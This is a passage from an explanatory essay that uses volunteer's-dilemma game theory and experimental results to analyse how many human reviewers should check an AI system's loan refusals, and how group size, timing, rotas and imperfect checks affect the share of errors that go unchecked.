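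Such a rule is fragile. Peña and colleagues show that the range of starting points from which a group reaches the good equilibrium shrinks to nothing as the group grows. With fifty reviewers and a cost ratio of 0.2, checking breaks down once more than about 5% of them skip it.

### When reviewers don't know how many others there are

An employee who takes files from a shared queue may not know who else is reviewing the same file. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* claims that the chance of success still falls in most variations of the game. It cites a 2018 paper by Adrian Hillenbrand and Fabian Winter, *Volunteering under population uncertainty*, as well as Battaglini and Palfrey, who find only that success *may* fall.

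Under at least one natural form of uncertainty about the number of reviewers, the chance that nobody checks does not rise as more people are invited. Suppose the number of people who open a file follows a Poisson distribution with an average of m, as it roughly would if many employees each had a small chance of opening it. Ana's estimate of how many *others* have opened it then follows the same distribution. The chance that none of them checks is e^(−mp), which must equal c/b in equilibrium. The chance that nobody at all checks the file is also e^(−mp), so it is c/b, or 20%, for any average number of readers above 1.6. Below that average, everyone who opens a file checks it, and the unchecked files are those that nobody opened. For a panel of known size, 20% is the limit that the chance approaches as the panel grows.

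Uncertainty helps most when Ana might be alone. If the chance that she is alone exceeds her cost ratio, she checks every file. Suppose the bank gives some files to one reviewer and the rest to three, and never reveals which is which. A reviewer who receives a file is more likely to be one of three than the share of three-reviewer files suggests, because each of those files goes to three people. At a cost ratio of 0.2, the bank would have to give at least 43% of files to a single reviewer before everybody always checked. If it gave only 20% of files to a single reviewer, each reviewer would skip 37% of her files, including 37% of those that nobody else had. Overall, 11% of files would go unchecked, compared with 7% if the bank told reviewers how many colleagues they had.

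*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* models people who don't know how many others they are connected to, and who choose how much effort to spend looking for a fact, not just whether to look. Whoever finds the fact shares it, much as one objection stops a refusal. A reviewer in this model keeps looking until another minute is no longer worth the effort. The value of that minute depends on her chance of finding the error during it, given that she hasn't found it yet, and on the chance that nobody else finds it.

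Each reviewer stops sooner when she has more colleagues. If reviewers find most errors in the first few minutes, as when the income on page one contradicts the payslip on page two, she stops while another minute would still have a good chance of finding the error. Skipping that minute makes sense only if the others are very likely to find the error, so larger groups miss fewer errors. If errors take a long time to find, as with a skilled forgery, reviewers find little in the early minutes and larger groups miss more. If each further minute gives the same chance of finding the error, group size makes no difference.

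### When reviewers care about one another

Archetti's *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009) applies the game to animals that give alarm calls when a predator approaches. A call protects the whole group but may draw the predator towards the caller. Among unrelated animals, the chance that nobody calls rises with group size, as in the basic game. Relatives have a genetic stake in one another's survival, so Archetti adds a fraction r of every other member's payoff to the caller's own.

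For reviewers, r could stand for how much Ana minds when a missed error puts her colleagues through the same awkward inquiry. Her check is then worth b[1 + r(n − 1)] to her when nobody else checks. If r is a quarter and the cost ratio is 0.2, the probability that nobody checks rises from 2.6% with two reviewers to 5.6% with five, then falls to 4.5% with ten and approaches zero as n grows. It falls because one check spares more colleagues in a larger group. Concern for the applicant raises the value of a check by the same amount in a group of any size, so it lowers the cost ratio, but the probability that nobody checks still rises with n.

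Archetti gets a best intermediate group size by also assuming that the harm to each member shrinks as the group grows. In most of his cases, the chance that nobody calls then rises at first, falls to a low point and rises again. He says the best size is unstable because outsiders always gain by joining. It is also the best only among groups of two or more, since a lone animal always calls if staying silent would harm it more than calling would.

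In a bank, the harm to each reviewer from a mistake may well shrink as more people share the blame. Suppose that Ana cares only about herself and that the reviewers divide a fixed loss of 10 equally. With two reviewers, each stands to lose 5, and both skip 16% of files. With three, all of them skip 46%. With five, each stands to lose only 2, which is no more than the cost of a check, so nobody has a reason to open a file.

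The last table shows the direction of each change as the number of reviewers rises from two (or three where the rule on skipping applies). Unless a row lists other values, b is 10 and c is 2.

| Change to the basic game | Chance of too few checks as reviewers join | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises | 20% |
| Private costs from 0 to 10 | Falls, but a lone reviewer does better | 0% |
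| Private costs from 0 to 20 | Falls, and a lone reviewer does worse | 0% |
| Private costs from 1 to 3 | Rises to about eight reviewers, then falls slightly | 10% |
| Known differences in cost, everybody randomises | Rises while such an equilibrium exists | Depends on the costs |
| Checkers split the cost equally | Rises | 7% |
| Cost falls exponentially with the number of checkers | Rises to three reviewers, then falls | 0.03% |
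| Two checks required | Rises | 28% |
| At most one reviewer may skip | Falls slightly (rises at higher costs) | 2.8% |
| Unknown number of reviewers, Poisson | Constant once the average exceeds 1.6 | 20% |
| Reviewers choose how long to look | Falls if errors show early, rises if they take long digging | Depends on the errors |
| Reviewers count colleagues' payoffs at a quarter | Rises to five reviewers, then falls | 0% |
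| Reviewers divide a fixed loss | Rises | 100% from five reviewers |

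## What changes when reviewers can wait, see each other or take turns?

So far, each reviewer has chosen once without seeing what the others did. The bank could instead send each refusal to Ana, then Ben, then Carla, and show Ben and Carla whether anyone before them examined the income records.

Carla is last in line. If somebody has already checked, she approves and gets 10. If nobody has, she gets 8 for checking and 0 for approving, so she checks. Ben can predict this, so when Ana has skipped the file, he leaves it to Carla and gets 10 instead of the 8 he would get by checking. Ana skips it for the same reason. Every file gets exactly one check, so the probability that nobody checks is zero, however many reviewers are in line. With three reviewers, the combined payoff is 28, the highest possible, although Carla does every check.

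Reasoning backwards from the last move rules out empty threats. Carla might announce that she will never check, hoping to make Ana do it. But if an unchecked file reached Carla, she would lose 8 by carrying out the threat, so Ana has no reason to believe it. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame-perfect* if everybody's plan would still be their best choice at every point the game could reach.

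The guarantee fails if checking may not be worth it for Carla. Suppose costs are private and spread evenly from 0 to 20, so half the time a check would cost her more than the 10 it brings. Ben expects to gain 5 by leaving an unchecked file to her, so he checks only when his cost is below 5. Ana expects to gain 6.25 by leaving it to the other two, so she checks only when her cost is below 3.75. Nobody checks 30% of files, compared with 39% when the three choose without seeing one another's choices.

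### A signature is not a check

In the bank's actual system, Carla sees only that Ana and Ben approved, not whether they opened the records, so she can't limit her checks to the files they skipped. Weesie (1994) writes in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that players "effectively choose simultaneously" when behaviour is unobserved. The result of the basic game therefore applies, and 8.9% of files go unchecked, even if the three approvals are hours apart.

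Carla's place in line could still single her out if everyone expects the last reviewer to check, but they might equally expect the first to do it. If reviewers can see only signatures, Ana may rely on the last reviewer while Carla relies on the first, and neither would see anything to correct the mistake. If checks are visible, Carla can't make this mistake because she can see whether Ana checked.

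### Holding out for somebody else

Suppose instead that the file sits in a shared queue, where anyone can check it at any time and everybody sees when somebody has. Each reviewer now has to decide how long to wait. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, in which delay hurts everyone but each person hopes that someone else will give in first. Weesie analysed this form of the volunteer's dilemma in 1993 and 1994.

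Let every hour that a file goes unchecked cost each reviewer an amount d, perhaps because the applicant keeps phoning. If each colleague gives in at a rate of h per hour, waiting a little longer saves Ana the cost c at a rate of (n − 1)h per hour. She is indifferent between checking and waiting when

(n − 1)hc = d

Someone in the group gives in at a rate of nh, so the average wait is (n − 1)c/(nd). If c is 2 and d is 0.25, two reviewers take 4 hours on average, three take 5.3 and ten take 7.2. The file always gets checked eventually, but larger groups take longer on average. Each reviewer's average payoff is still 8, because any of them could always get that by checking at once.

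As in the simultaneous game, private costs can reverse the effect of group size. Weesie found that if players are uncertain enough about one another's costs and benefits, larger groups may be more likely to produce the good.

It helps more if the reviewers know who finds checking easiest, provided the waiting must end at some point. Suppose an unchecked file does a little harm every day until the end of the year. Near the end, a check prevents too little harm to be worth making. If checking is easiest for Ana, it will still be worthwhile for her on some days when it no longer is for Ben and Carla. She has nobody to wait for on those days, so she would check. Ben and Carla know this, so they don't check in the days before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. Ana therefore checks immediately. This is more sensible than the simultaneous equilibrium in which everybody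 randomises, where training Ana made her check less often.

People don't seem to reason this way. In *Volunteering a Public Service*, the results of a waiting-game experiment contradict the idea that participants saw the game's unique subgame-perfect equilibrium as the obvious way to play. In *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) had groups of nine play a game in which everybody's payoff fell as time passed. The groups mostly failed to settle on one person who would volunteer immediately, but on average people volunteered earlier than the theory predicted. Some were much more inclined to free-ride than others.

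Lin (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, simplified that game to two players and ran it with 112 students in Taiwan. Each chose in advance when to stop a 30-step countdown, or never to stop it. The person who stopped it first gave up 90% of the gain in one version and 70% in the other. Playing against other people, participants chose never to stop the countdown 51% of the time at the higher cost and 28.5% at the lower. By Lin's equations, selfish players would make that choice 65% and 21% of the time.

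Lin also had the participants play against a computer that copied other participants' earlier choices. At the higher cost, the share who volunteered immediately rose from about 5% to 19%. Lin attributes the difference to envy, since a computer doesn't enjoy the money it gets from somebody else's effort. If so, Ana may be holding out partly because she resents doing Ben's work, and the payoffs *b* and *c* don't include that resentment.

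### When the decision takes effect at a deadline

Suppose the bank posts its refusals at five o'clock and an unchecked file does no harm before then. No reviewer has a reason to check at noon, because somebody else might do it by four. They all wait until the last moment, when there is no time left to see what the others do. They are then playing the simultaneous game again, and the same share of files goes out unchecked.

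Babcock, Recalde and colleagues tested a game like this in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017). They put 150 students into anonymous groups of three, reshuffled for each of ten rounds. A group had two minutes to find one volunteer, who earned $1.25 while the other two earned $2. If nobody volunteered, all three earned $1. In terms of the reviewer game, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.75, so volunteering is expensive. If several people clicked at the same moment, the computer picked one of them at random to bear the cost, as in the lottery that Weesie and Franzen compared with cost sharing.

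The symmetric equilibrium predicts that 54% of groups will find a volunteer, but in the experiment 84% did. Success fell from 88% in the first five rounds to 80% in the last five. Two-thirds of the volunteers clicked in the last two seconds, which fits the theory well. The experiment can't show whether the two minutes of waiting helped, because no groups played without the clock.

Women volunteered in 3.4 of the ten rounds on average and men in 2.3. When Babcock and colleagues ran sessions with only men or only women, the two sexes volunteered equally often. They conclude that the gap probably came from a shared belief that women would give in. In another version, an outsider asked one member of each group to volunteer. The outsiders asked women more often, and women agreed more often. Even when no rule assigns the checking, a group may have an unspoken expectation about who will do it, and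 the same people may keep doing the work.

A click takes a moment, but the bank's check takes twenty minutes, so a reviewer has to start by 4:40 to finish before the letter goes. Starting at 4:50 leaves time to examine only half the records. If the three reviewers can't see whether a colleague has opened the file, they effectively all choose at once at 4:40. Showing who has started would help only if somebody started early enough for the others to react.

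Fewer files go unchecked if delay before the deadline is unpleasant for the reviewers. Suppose every reviewer loses 0.25 for each of the eight working hours before five o'clock that a file stays unchecked. With three reviewers giving in at the rate worked out above, 78% of files are checked by five o'clock. The usual last-minute game then leaves 8.9% of the remaining files unchecked, or 2.0% of all files. The share of all files left unchecked is 0.5% with two reviewers and 5.5% with ten, so larger groups still do worse. The reviewers are no better off, because the annoyance of delay cancels out what they gain from fewer mistakes.

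### Almost at once, or never

Some decisions have no deadline. If the AI system freezes an account until a reviewer lifts the freeze, a late check is still useful, and the delay is the only harm to the customer. Battaglini and Palfrey analyse a game of this kind in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (2024). Each member has a private cost, everybody can see who has acted, and the game continues in rounds until enough members have acted.

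When one person is enough, each round has a cut-off, and anybody whose cost is below it acts. The cut-off x in the first round makes a reviewer indifferent between checking now and waiting one more round:

b − x = b(1 − R) + δR(b − x)

Here R is the chance that no colleague checks in this round, and δ is the fraction of the payoff that remains after a round's delay. If nobody checks, everyone learns that the others' costs are above the cut-off, and the next cut-off is higher. The cut-offs rise towards the benefit b, so somebody eventually checks as long as at least one person's cost is below b.

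Suppose costs range from 0 to 20, the benefit is 10, and the payoff shrinks by 5% per hour. With three reviewers, each checks in the first hour only if their cost is below 1.9. This cut-off rises to 2.9 in the second hour and 3.6 in the third. It was 5.4 when the reviewers could choose only once, so the chance to wait makes them more reluctant at first. About half the files are still unchecked after four hours, but only 12.5% are never checked, compared with 39% when reviewers choose only once. With ten reviewers, more than half the files are checked within two hours and only 0.1% are never checked.

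Battaglini and Palfrey prove that a larger group succeeds sooner and leaves no member worse off, even though each member has a lower cut-off. As the group grows without limit, success becomes immediate. If people can instead react faster, some loss remains however short the rounds are, because they hold out for more of them.

As in the simultaneous game, this good news depends on some members having costs close to zero, which is unlikely for a twenty-minute check.

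The process can get stuck if more than one person must act. After a few quiet rounds, the remaining members may decide that too few others are willing, and stop for good. For very large groups, Battaglini and Palfrey find that success comes either instantly or never, depending on how fast the required number grows with the group. Instant success is possible if the required number is fixed, such as two checks. If a fixed share must act, even one person in a hundred, a large enough group fails. These results don't carry over to a panel of three, which can easily succeed in a later round.

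### Taking turns

Reviewers who share many files can take turns checking them. If Ana checks the first file, Ben the second and Carla the third, and they keep rotating in that order, every file gets one check and each reviewer's average payoff is 9.33 instead of 8.

Reviewers can keep to a rota without the threat of retaliation. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma needs that threat because each player gains by cheating on any given day. With a rota, Ana expects Ben and Carla to skip the file on her turn, so checking is her best choice, even if nobody could see whether she had done it. By contrast, an agreement that each reviewer checks 74% of files, the best rate if all use the same one, would need policing. A rota is also harder to keep if the others can see an unchecked file and still have time to check it, because Ana can then skip her turn and wait for them to step in.

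Reviewers who can't talk beforehand have to start taking turns without agreeing to. In the symmetric equilibrium, there is a 33% chance that exactly one of the three checks, and when this happens it can suggest who should go next. But reviewers need to see who checked, and a list of identical approvals doesn't show that.

*The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) reviews earlier laboratory experiments in which groups with equal costs often took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost did most of the volunteering. In the paper's first study, 192 people played 48 rounds in fixed groups of three and saw everybody's choices after each round. The benefit was 80 cents and volunteering cost 50 cents, except that in half the groups one member paid only 30. The researchers expected people who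 care about equal outcomes to take turns more, but groups with more of these people took turns less.

A second study by Przepiorka and colleagues found that making one member stand out did not produce a single regular volunteer unless that member's cost of volunteering was also lower. This suggests that the order of names on a screen would not settle who checks, at least among people who play repeatedly.

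Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, found the same pattern in pairs. Players took turns when their costs were equal, and the low-cost player volunteered more when costs differed. In three-person games, Riyanto and Roy, in *Path of intertemporal cooperation and limits to turn-taking behavior*, found that players seldom took turns when each knew only their own resources, or when taking turns was inefficient. Reviewers who can't tell how busy their colleagues are may also find it hard to take turns.

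A rota works because everybody can see the same signal, such as the file number, and knows from it whose turn it is. Physicists have also proposed using a shared quantum state as the signal. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Hebdon and Koh, 2026) studies a game with shared costs in which the players act on such a state. With enough entanglement, groups of up to nine have an equilibrium in which everybody volunteers and bears an equal share of one cost. Each player's payoff is then b − c/n, the same as their average payoff under a rota.

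## What do people do when the game is played for money?

In the basic game, each member of a larger group volunteers less often, and it is more likely that nobody volunteers. Economists have tested both predictions by having groups play for small sums. Instead of checking a file, a player volunteers by clicking a button that costs them money. Players usually choose at the same time, cannot talk, and know the group's size and payoffs, so a laboratory fits the theory's assumptions better than a bank does.

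Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Each player got 1 if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The cost ratio was 0.25, because each player gained 0.8 from having a volunteer. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

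*Application*, a chapter of an online book on estimating such models, re-analyses these data. The table compares the chapter's fitted volunteering rates with the equilibrium rates. Both "nobody volunteers" columns assume that players choose independently.

| Group size | Each volunteers (equilibrium) | Each volunteers (fitted to data) | Nobody volunteers (equilibrium) | Nobody volunteers (from fitted rates) |
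|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

People in pairs volunteer less often than theory predicts, and people in groups of six or more volunteer more often than it predicts. From three players to twelve, group size quadruples but the fitted rate of volunteering falls only by a factor of 2.5, so the larger group is still more likely to have at least one volunteer.

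Other experiments had similar results. Guha reports that Healy and Pate, also at a cost ratio of 0.25, found volunteering rates of 51% in pairs and 26% in groups of six. If players choose independently, nobody volunteers in 24% of the pairs and 17% of the groups of six. The larger groups do better mostly because the pairs fail nearly four times as often as the 6% expected in equilibrium. Guha also summarises a 2020 paper by Campos-Mercade on a game where people choose how soon to help somebody. As the group grows, each person becomes less likely to help and slower to do it, but the victim becomes more likely to get help.

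### Groups of a hundred

These groups are small enough that the theory's prediction might still hold in larger ones. Franzen (1995) used a questionnaire to ask 203 people whether they would volunteer in a group with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 50 or 100 others. Kopányi-Peuker reports that the rate did not fall steadily with group size and was higher than the equilibrium predicts. According to Guha, groups of more than nine always had a volunteer. This evidence is weak because, if Franzen spread the 203 people evenly, about 25 answered for each group size, too few to fill even one group of 51 or 101. Accounts also differ on whether the payments were real. Kopányi-Peuker writes that Franzen paid the participants afterwards, while Bergstrom and colleagues describe the payments as hypothetical.

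Kopányi-Peuker ran the game with real groups of up to 103 people. Her 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, had just finished an unrelated experiment and did not know another was coming. Each made a single choice. If at least one member of the group volunteered, everybody got €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Cost | Each volunteers (equilibrium) | Each volunteers (observed) | Groups with no volunteer (equilibrium) | Groups with no volunteer (observed) |
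|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 59% |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 48% | 0 of 6 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 79% | 0 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 49% | 0 of 1 |
| 39 | €8 | 1% | 23% | 80% | 0 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 0 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | 0 of 1 |

The theory is fairly accurate for groups of three. It predicts that 65% of them will succeed at the lower cost and 28% at the higher cost, and the actual rates were 67% and 41%. It is far off for larger groups, where it predicts almost no volunteering. About one person in five still volunteered in groups of 39 or more, and the higher cost made a clear difference only in groups of three. Because people volunteered more often than predicted, they also earned much more. When volunteering cost €8, members of groups of 15 earned about €9 each on average, compared with €2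 each in equilibrium.

All 16 groups of 15 or more had a volunteer, but some were lucky. If each person volunteers 11% of the time, the chance that all 15 people in a group decline is 0.89¹⁵, or 17%. The chance that six such groups all have a volunteer is then about one in three. If each person volunteers 20% of the time, the chance that all 15 decline is 3.5%.

The theory's second prediction, about the group, reverses because people's willingness to volunteer doesn't fall towards zero in these experiments. In the equilibrium, p falls towards zero, nearly in proportion to 1/n, as people join. If p instead stops falling at some floor f, the chance that nobody volunteers is at most (1 − f)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any floor above zero. With a floor of 20%, this limit is 51% for groups of three, 3.5% for groups of 15 and about one in 6,000 for groups of 39.

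### A quarter of an hour of real work

In the laboratory experiments, volunteering costs money. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025), it takes extra work instead. Workers on a German website for small online tasks answered an ordinary job advertisement that didn't mention an experiment. For €0.90, each rated 30 comments from an online forum for sentiment and hate speech, which took 14.5 minutes on average. They then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If anybody in the team did so, every member would get a further €0.90. The 2,142 workers who completed the study were in teams of 3, 30 or 300.

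Between 51% and 55% of people volunteered, whatever the size of the team, so even the theory's first prediction fails in this experiment. In a replication with 2,733 workers, 52% to 55% volunteered. In a team of 300, more than 150 people offered to do a job that needed one person. In teams of three, a rate of 51% would leave the work undone about 12% of the time.

When asked afterwards, 93% of the workers remembered the size of their team, so few had overlooked it. In a version where the bonus depended only on a worker's own decision, 68% took on the extra work, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. So people found the work a burden, and some left it to others when they could. In *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020), an earlier version of the study with teams of up to 400, the researchers also left some workers unsure how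 many others were in the team, which made no difference either.

Workers' beliefs explain part of the result. Those in teams of 30 and 300 put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at about 70%, when it was practically 100%, so many evidently thought their own effort might matter. But workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, by half a point for each additional percentage point of confidence. A purely selfish player would do the reverse. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look lazy, to themselves or to the employer, when they expected others to volunteer. Or the decision may have shaped the belief, if people who had decided to volunteer assumed that others would too. The researchers measured beliefs without changing them, so the data can't separate these explanations.

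The researchers also suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, because the ratings were for research on hate speech. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these participants, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of three to 55% in teams of 30. Among those who believed that the work was useful, it fell from 73% to 64%, a drop the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They conclude that a sense of purpose dampens strategic thinking. The evidence for this is weak, because the two drops differ by only 8 points, and with about 85 people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Even at the 55% rate, a team of 30 would almost certainly have at least one volunteer.

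### Mistakes, habits and eager helpers

Several explanations compete for why p stops falling. Goeree and colleagues favour *quantal response equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who would gain a single cent by skipping always skips. In a quantal response equilibrium people choose better options more often but not always, and they expect the same of everybody else. In its usual form the odds of volunteering are

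p/(1 − p) = e^(λ[b(1 − p)^(n−1) − c])

The expression in square brackets is a player's average gain from volunteering rather than not, which is zero in the Nash equilibrium. The number λ measures how sharply people respond to that gain. At λ = 0 they volunteer with probability 1/2, and as λ grows they approach the Nash equilibrium.

Under the formula, each person's chance of volunteering has a floor. In a very large group, one person's help almost never matters, so the term with b disappears and the gain from volunteering is −c. The odds that a person volunteers are then e^(−λc). *Application* estimates λ at about 11.1 for the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, where c was 0.2. That makes the floor 10%, so in a large enough group somebody will almost surely volunteer. The noise that keeps the chance above zero may be mistakes, but it can also stand for moods and private reasons that the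 experimenter cannot see, much like the hidden costs in Harsanyi's argument.

The floor that noise puts under the volunteering rate drops quickly as the stakes rise. If the experimenters doubled every payoff and λ stayed at 11.1, the floor would fall from 10% to about 1%. In groups of twelve, each person would then volunteer 16% of the time instead of 20%, and nobody would volunteer in 13.1% of groups instead of 7%. Groups of three would still fail 12.5% of the time, so groups of twelve would do slightly worse, as in the original theory. Nobody knows whether λ would stay the same, and people may be less precise about a dull task than about money. Still, large groups succeed in this model because the players have little to lose.

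Noise also doesn't fully explain the results for large groups. In the group of 103, 21% volunteered at a cost of €5. If noise alone explained that, then with the same λ we would expect about 11%, or 10 people, to volunteer in the group of 92, where the cost was €8, but about 17 did.

Another explanation is that people learn from a little experience instead of calculating what to do. Guha credits Tutić (2014) with applying this idea, called *procedural rationality*, to the volunteer's dilemma. A player tries volunteering once and not volunteering once, then sticks to whichever paid more. Not volunteering pays more unless nobody else volunteered on that occasion. The share who end up volunteering, p, therefore satisfies p = (1 − p)^(n−1), which doesn't depend on the cost c. This gives 38% in groups of three, 13% in groups of 15 and 3% in groups of 100. Nobody volunteers in 24%, 12% and 3% of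 these groups, so the chance falls with size, as in most of the experiments. The predicted rates of individual volunteering don't match the experiments, however. Kopányi-Peuker observed about 20% in her largest groups, several times the predicted rate, and found that cost did matter in her groups of three. Her participants also played only once, so they had no earlier rounds to learn from.

Some people may want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to count them. Everyone in a group except one unlucky member received $10, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member would end up with as much as the giver. Players had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first volunteer paid. Before the clock started, they could tick a box to volunteer at the first possible moment. A player who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money would wait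 until the last moment in case someone else volunteered, so ticking the box suggests a wish to be the giver. The researchers call these players "let-me-do-it" types.

They made up 22% of players when giving cost $1 and 15% when it cost $4. When the experimenters announced the giver's name at the end, the shares rose to 36% and 19%. About a fifth of players at the lower cost and two-fifths at the higher would not give even when nobody else could.

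Bergstrom and colleagues argue that an eager minority can do the job in large groups whenever a few helpers are enough. Goeree and colleagues likewise found that individuals differed more than plain quantal response predicts. They tried adding a "warm glow" from volunteering to their model and, separately, a dislike of volunteering when somebody else has done it too. However, Kopányi-Peuker's volunteers agreed more strongly in a questionnaire that they wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they wanted to make everybody better off, which suggests that their motive was not pure generosity. They sound like the cautious reviewer who checks every file to be sure of 8.

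Guha models such caution by supposing that some people assume nobody else will act and always volunteer, while the rest weigh the odds and free-ride on the cautious ones. If a fifth of people are cautious and the cost ratio is 0.1, the chance of no volunteer rises from 0.9% for two people to 3.2% for four, then drops to zero at five. The drop to zero depends on assuming that every group of five contains exactly one cautious member. If each person instead has a one-in-five chance of being cautious, a third of such groups contain none. The share of cautious people is also uncertain, ranging from about 5% to more than half of participants in the studies that Guha cites.

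### Eager colleagues in a small panel

An eager minority does not reduce the chance that nobody checks on a small panel if the other members know about it. In the bank example, where the cost ratio is 0.2, suppose that 15% of employees always check because they like to be thorough. The others are selfish and know the 15% figure, but can't tell who the eager ones are. As in the basic game, a selfish reviewer on a panel of three is indifferent only if each colleague checks 55% of the time on average. Since 15% always check, the selfish reviewers check less, 47% of the time, which keeps the average at 55%. Nobody checks 8.9% of the files, the same as without the eager employees.

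This continues until the equilibrium rate of checking falls to 15%, at about eleven reviewers. Beyond that point only the eager reviewers check, and adding reviewers lowers the chance that nobody does, from 17% with eleven to 9% with fifteen and 4% with twenty, which is as low as with two.

Campos-Mercade's 2019 model, as Guha describes it, includes people who would not help even if they were alone. If a fifth of the bank's employees are like this, a lone reviewer leaves 20% of files unchecked. Two reviewers leave only 4% unchecked, because every willing employee checks. With three reviewers, the willing ones begin to free-ride and the unchecked share rises to 8.9%, and with ten it reaches 16.7%. Every panel does better than a lone reviewer, and a panel of two does best. This may explain part of the disagreement between theory and common sense about whether a second reviewer helps, since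 one does help when some people never check.

### From one click to forty files

The experiments give good reason to doubt that a large group of reviewers would leave everything unchecked, but they are less informative about the panels organisations really use, which seldom have more than five members. The results for groups that small are not encouraging. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer at one cost, and well over half had none at the other. Healy and Pate's pairs also did worse than the equilibrium prediction. Even in the online job, where people were most willing to volunteer, a team of three would have had no volunteer about one time in nine.

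The 20-minute check also differs from volunteering in most of the laboratory games, where a player helps just by clicking and the experimenter deducts the price. At the bank, a reviewer can avoid the work by clicking "approve", or can open the file, glance at one page and close it. The online job is closer to the bank's situation because the volunteers had to judge 30 comments, but each worker faced the choice only once.

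Repetition is the largest gap between these experiments and Ana's job. Suppose 40 files reach her every day. Checking all of them would take more than 13 hours. Even a floor of 20% means checking eight files, which takes two hours and forty minutes a day that she could leave to others, for as long as she holds the job. It is easier to be generous once, for a few euros, in front of an experimenter. Kopányi-Peuker thinks that repeated play might have brought her groups closer to the equilibrium, or left a few people doing all the volunteering. Goeree and colleagues found that volunteering can survive 20 rounds, but their players had no backlog. In Babcock and colleagues' two-minute game, groups became less successful over only ten rounds. Experiments in which people monitor automated systems for hours are a better guide to lasting attention than any of these.

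The floor must also hold for everybody at once, which is doubtful for colleagues with the same workload. Suppose that 15 employees each check 26% of files on three days out of four, and 2% on the fourth day, when the whole department is busy. Each checks 20% on average. Fifteen independent reviewers who checked 20% every day would leave 3.5% of files unchecked, but these 15 would leave 19%, nearly all on the busy days.

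## What follows when the AI is usually right and checks are imperfect?

In the basic game, every check brings the full benefit *b*. At the bank, most checks achieve nothing, because most of the AI system's refusals are correct, and a reviewer who opens a wrong one may miss the error. Let *q* be the probability that a refusal is wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds the error in a wrong refusal, and *L* what each reviewer loses if a wrong refusal goes out. A check still costs *c*. Suppose for now that the reviewers know these numbers, that they miss errors independently of one another, and that a check never stops a correct refusal.

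Ana's check matters only if the refusal is wrong, she finds the error, and none of her n − 1 colleagues does. If each colleague checks with probability p, each catches the error with probability pd, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − pd)^(n−1). On average her check is therefore worth

qdL(1 − pd)^(n−1)

It costs c, so she gains by checking if (1 − pd)^(n−1) is greater than

k = c/(qdL)

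Here k replaces the cost ratio c/b. It is the cost of a check divided by what the check would be worth if nobody else looked.

If k is above 1, a check isn't worthwhile even for a reviewer working alone, and every error escapes. If k is below 1 and the panel is small, everybody checks. Even if all of Ana's colleagues check, they all miss an error with probability (1 − d)^(n−1), and while that is at least k, her own check is worthwhile too. A wrong decision then escapes with probability (1 − d)^n, which falls as the panel grows. In a larger panel, Ana's check wouldn't be worthwhile if all her colleagues checked, so the reviewers randomise, each checking with the probability p that makes (1 − pd)^(n−1) equal k. Each of them lets an error through with probability k^(1/(n−1)), and all n do with probability k^(n/(n−1)). This is the formula for perfect checks with k in place of c/b, and it rises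 with n.

Suppose one refusal in ten is wrong, a check finds 60% of errors and costs 3, and an escaped error costs each reviewer 500. A lone reviewer's check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 500 = 30, so k is 3/30, or 0.1.

| Reviewers | Each checks | Average number of checks | Wrong refusals that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 40% |
| 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 16% |
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 89% | 3.57 | 4.6% |
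| 5 | 73% | 3.65 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 38% | 3.76 | 7.7% |
| Limit | 0% | 3.84 | 10% |

These results are calculated from the model, not observed among reviewers. With up to three reviewers, everyone checks every file. With four, reviewers skip a few files and rely on others to check them, but fewer errors escape than with three. Each reviewer added after the fourth increases the number of escaped errors. Ten reviewers make more checks per file on average than four, yet let more errors through, because some files get many checks while others get one or none.

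The best panel here has four members. In general, the best size is either the largest panel in which everybody checks or one member more. A panel of more than one is best whenever k² is below 1 − d. With k at 0.1, that holds unless a check catches at least 99% of errors. With k at 0.5, it holds only if a check catches less than 75% of errors. Otherwise a lone reviewer does best, as in the basic game.

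The best panel is larger when each check finds fewer errors. If a check finds 90% of errors and the rest of the example stays the same, the best panel is two people, who miss 1%. If a check finds only 20%, the best panel is seven people, who miss about 25%.

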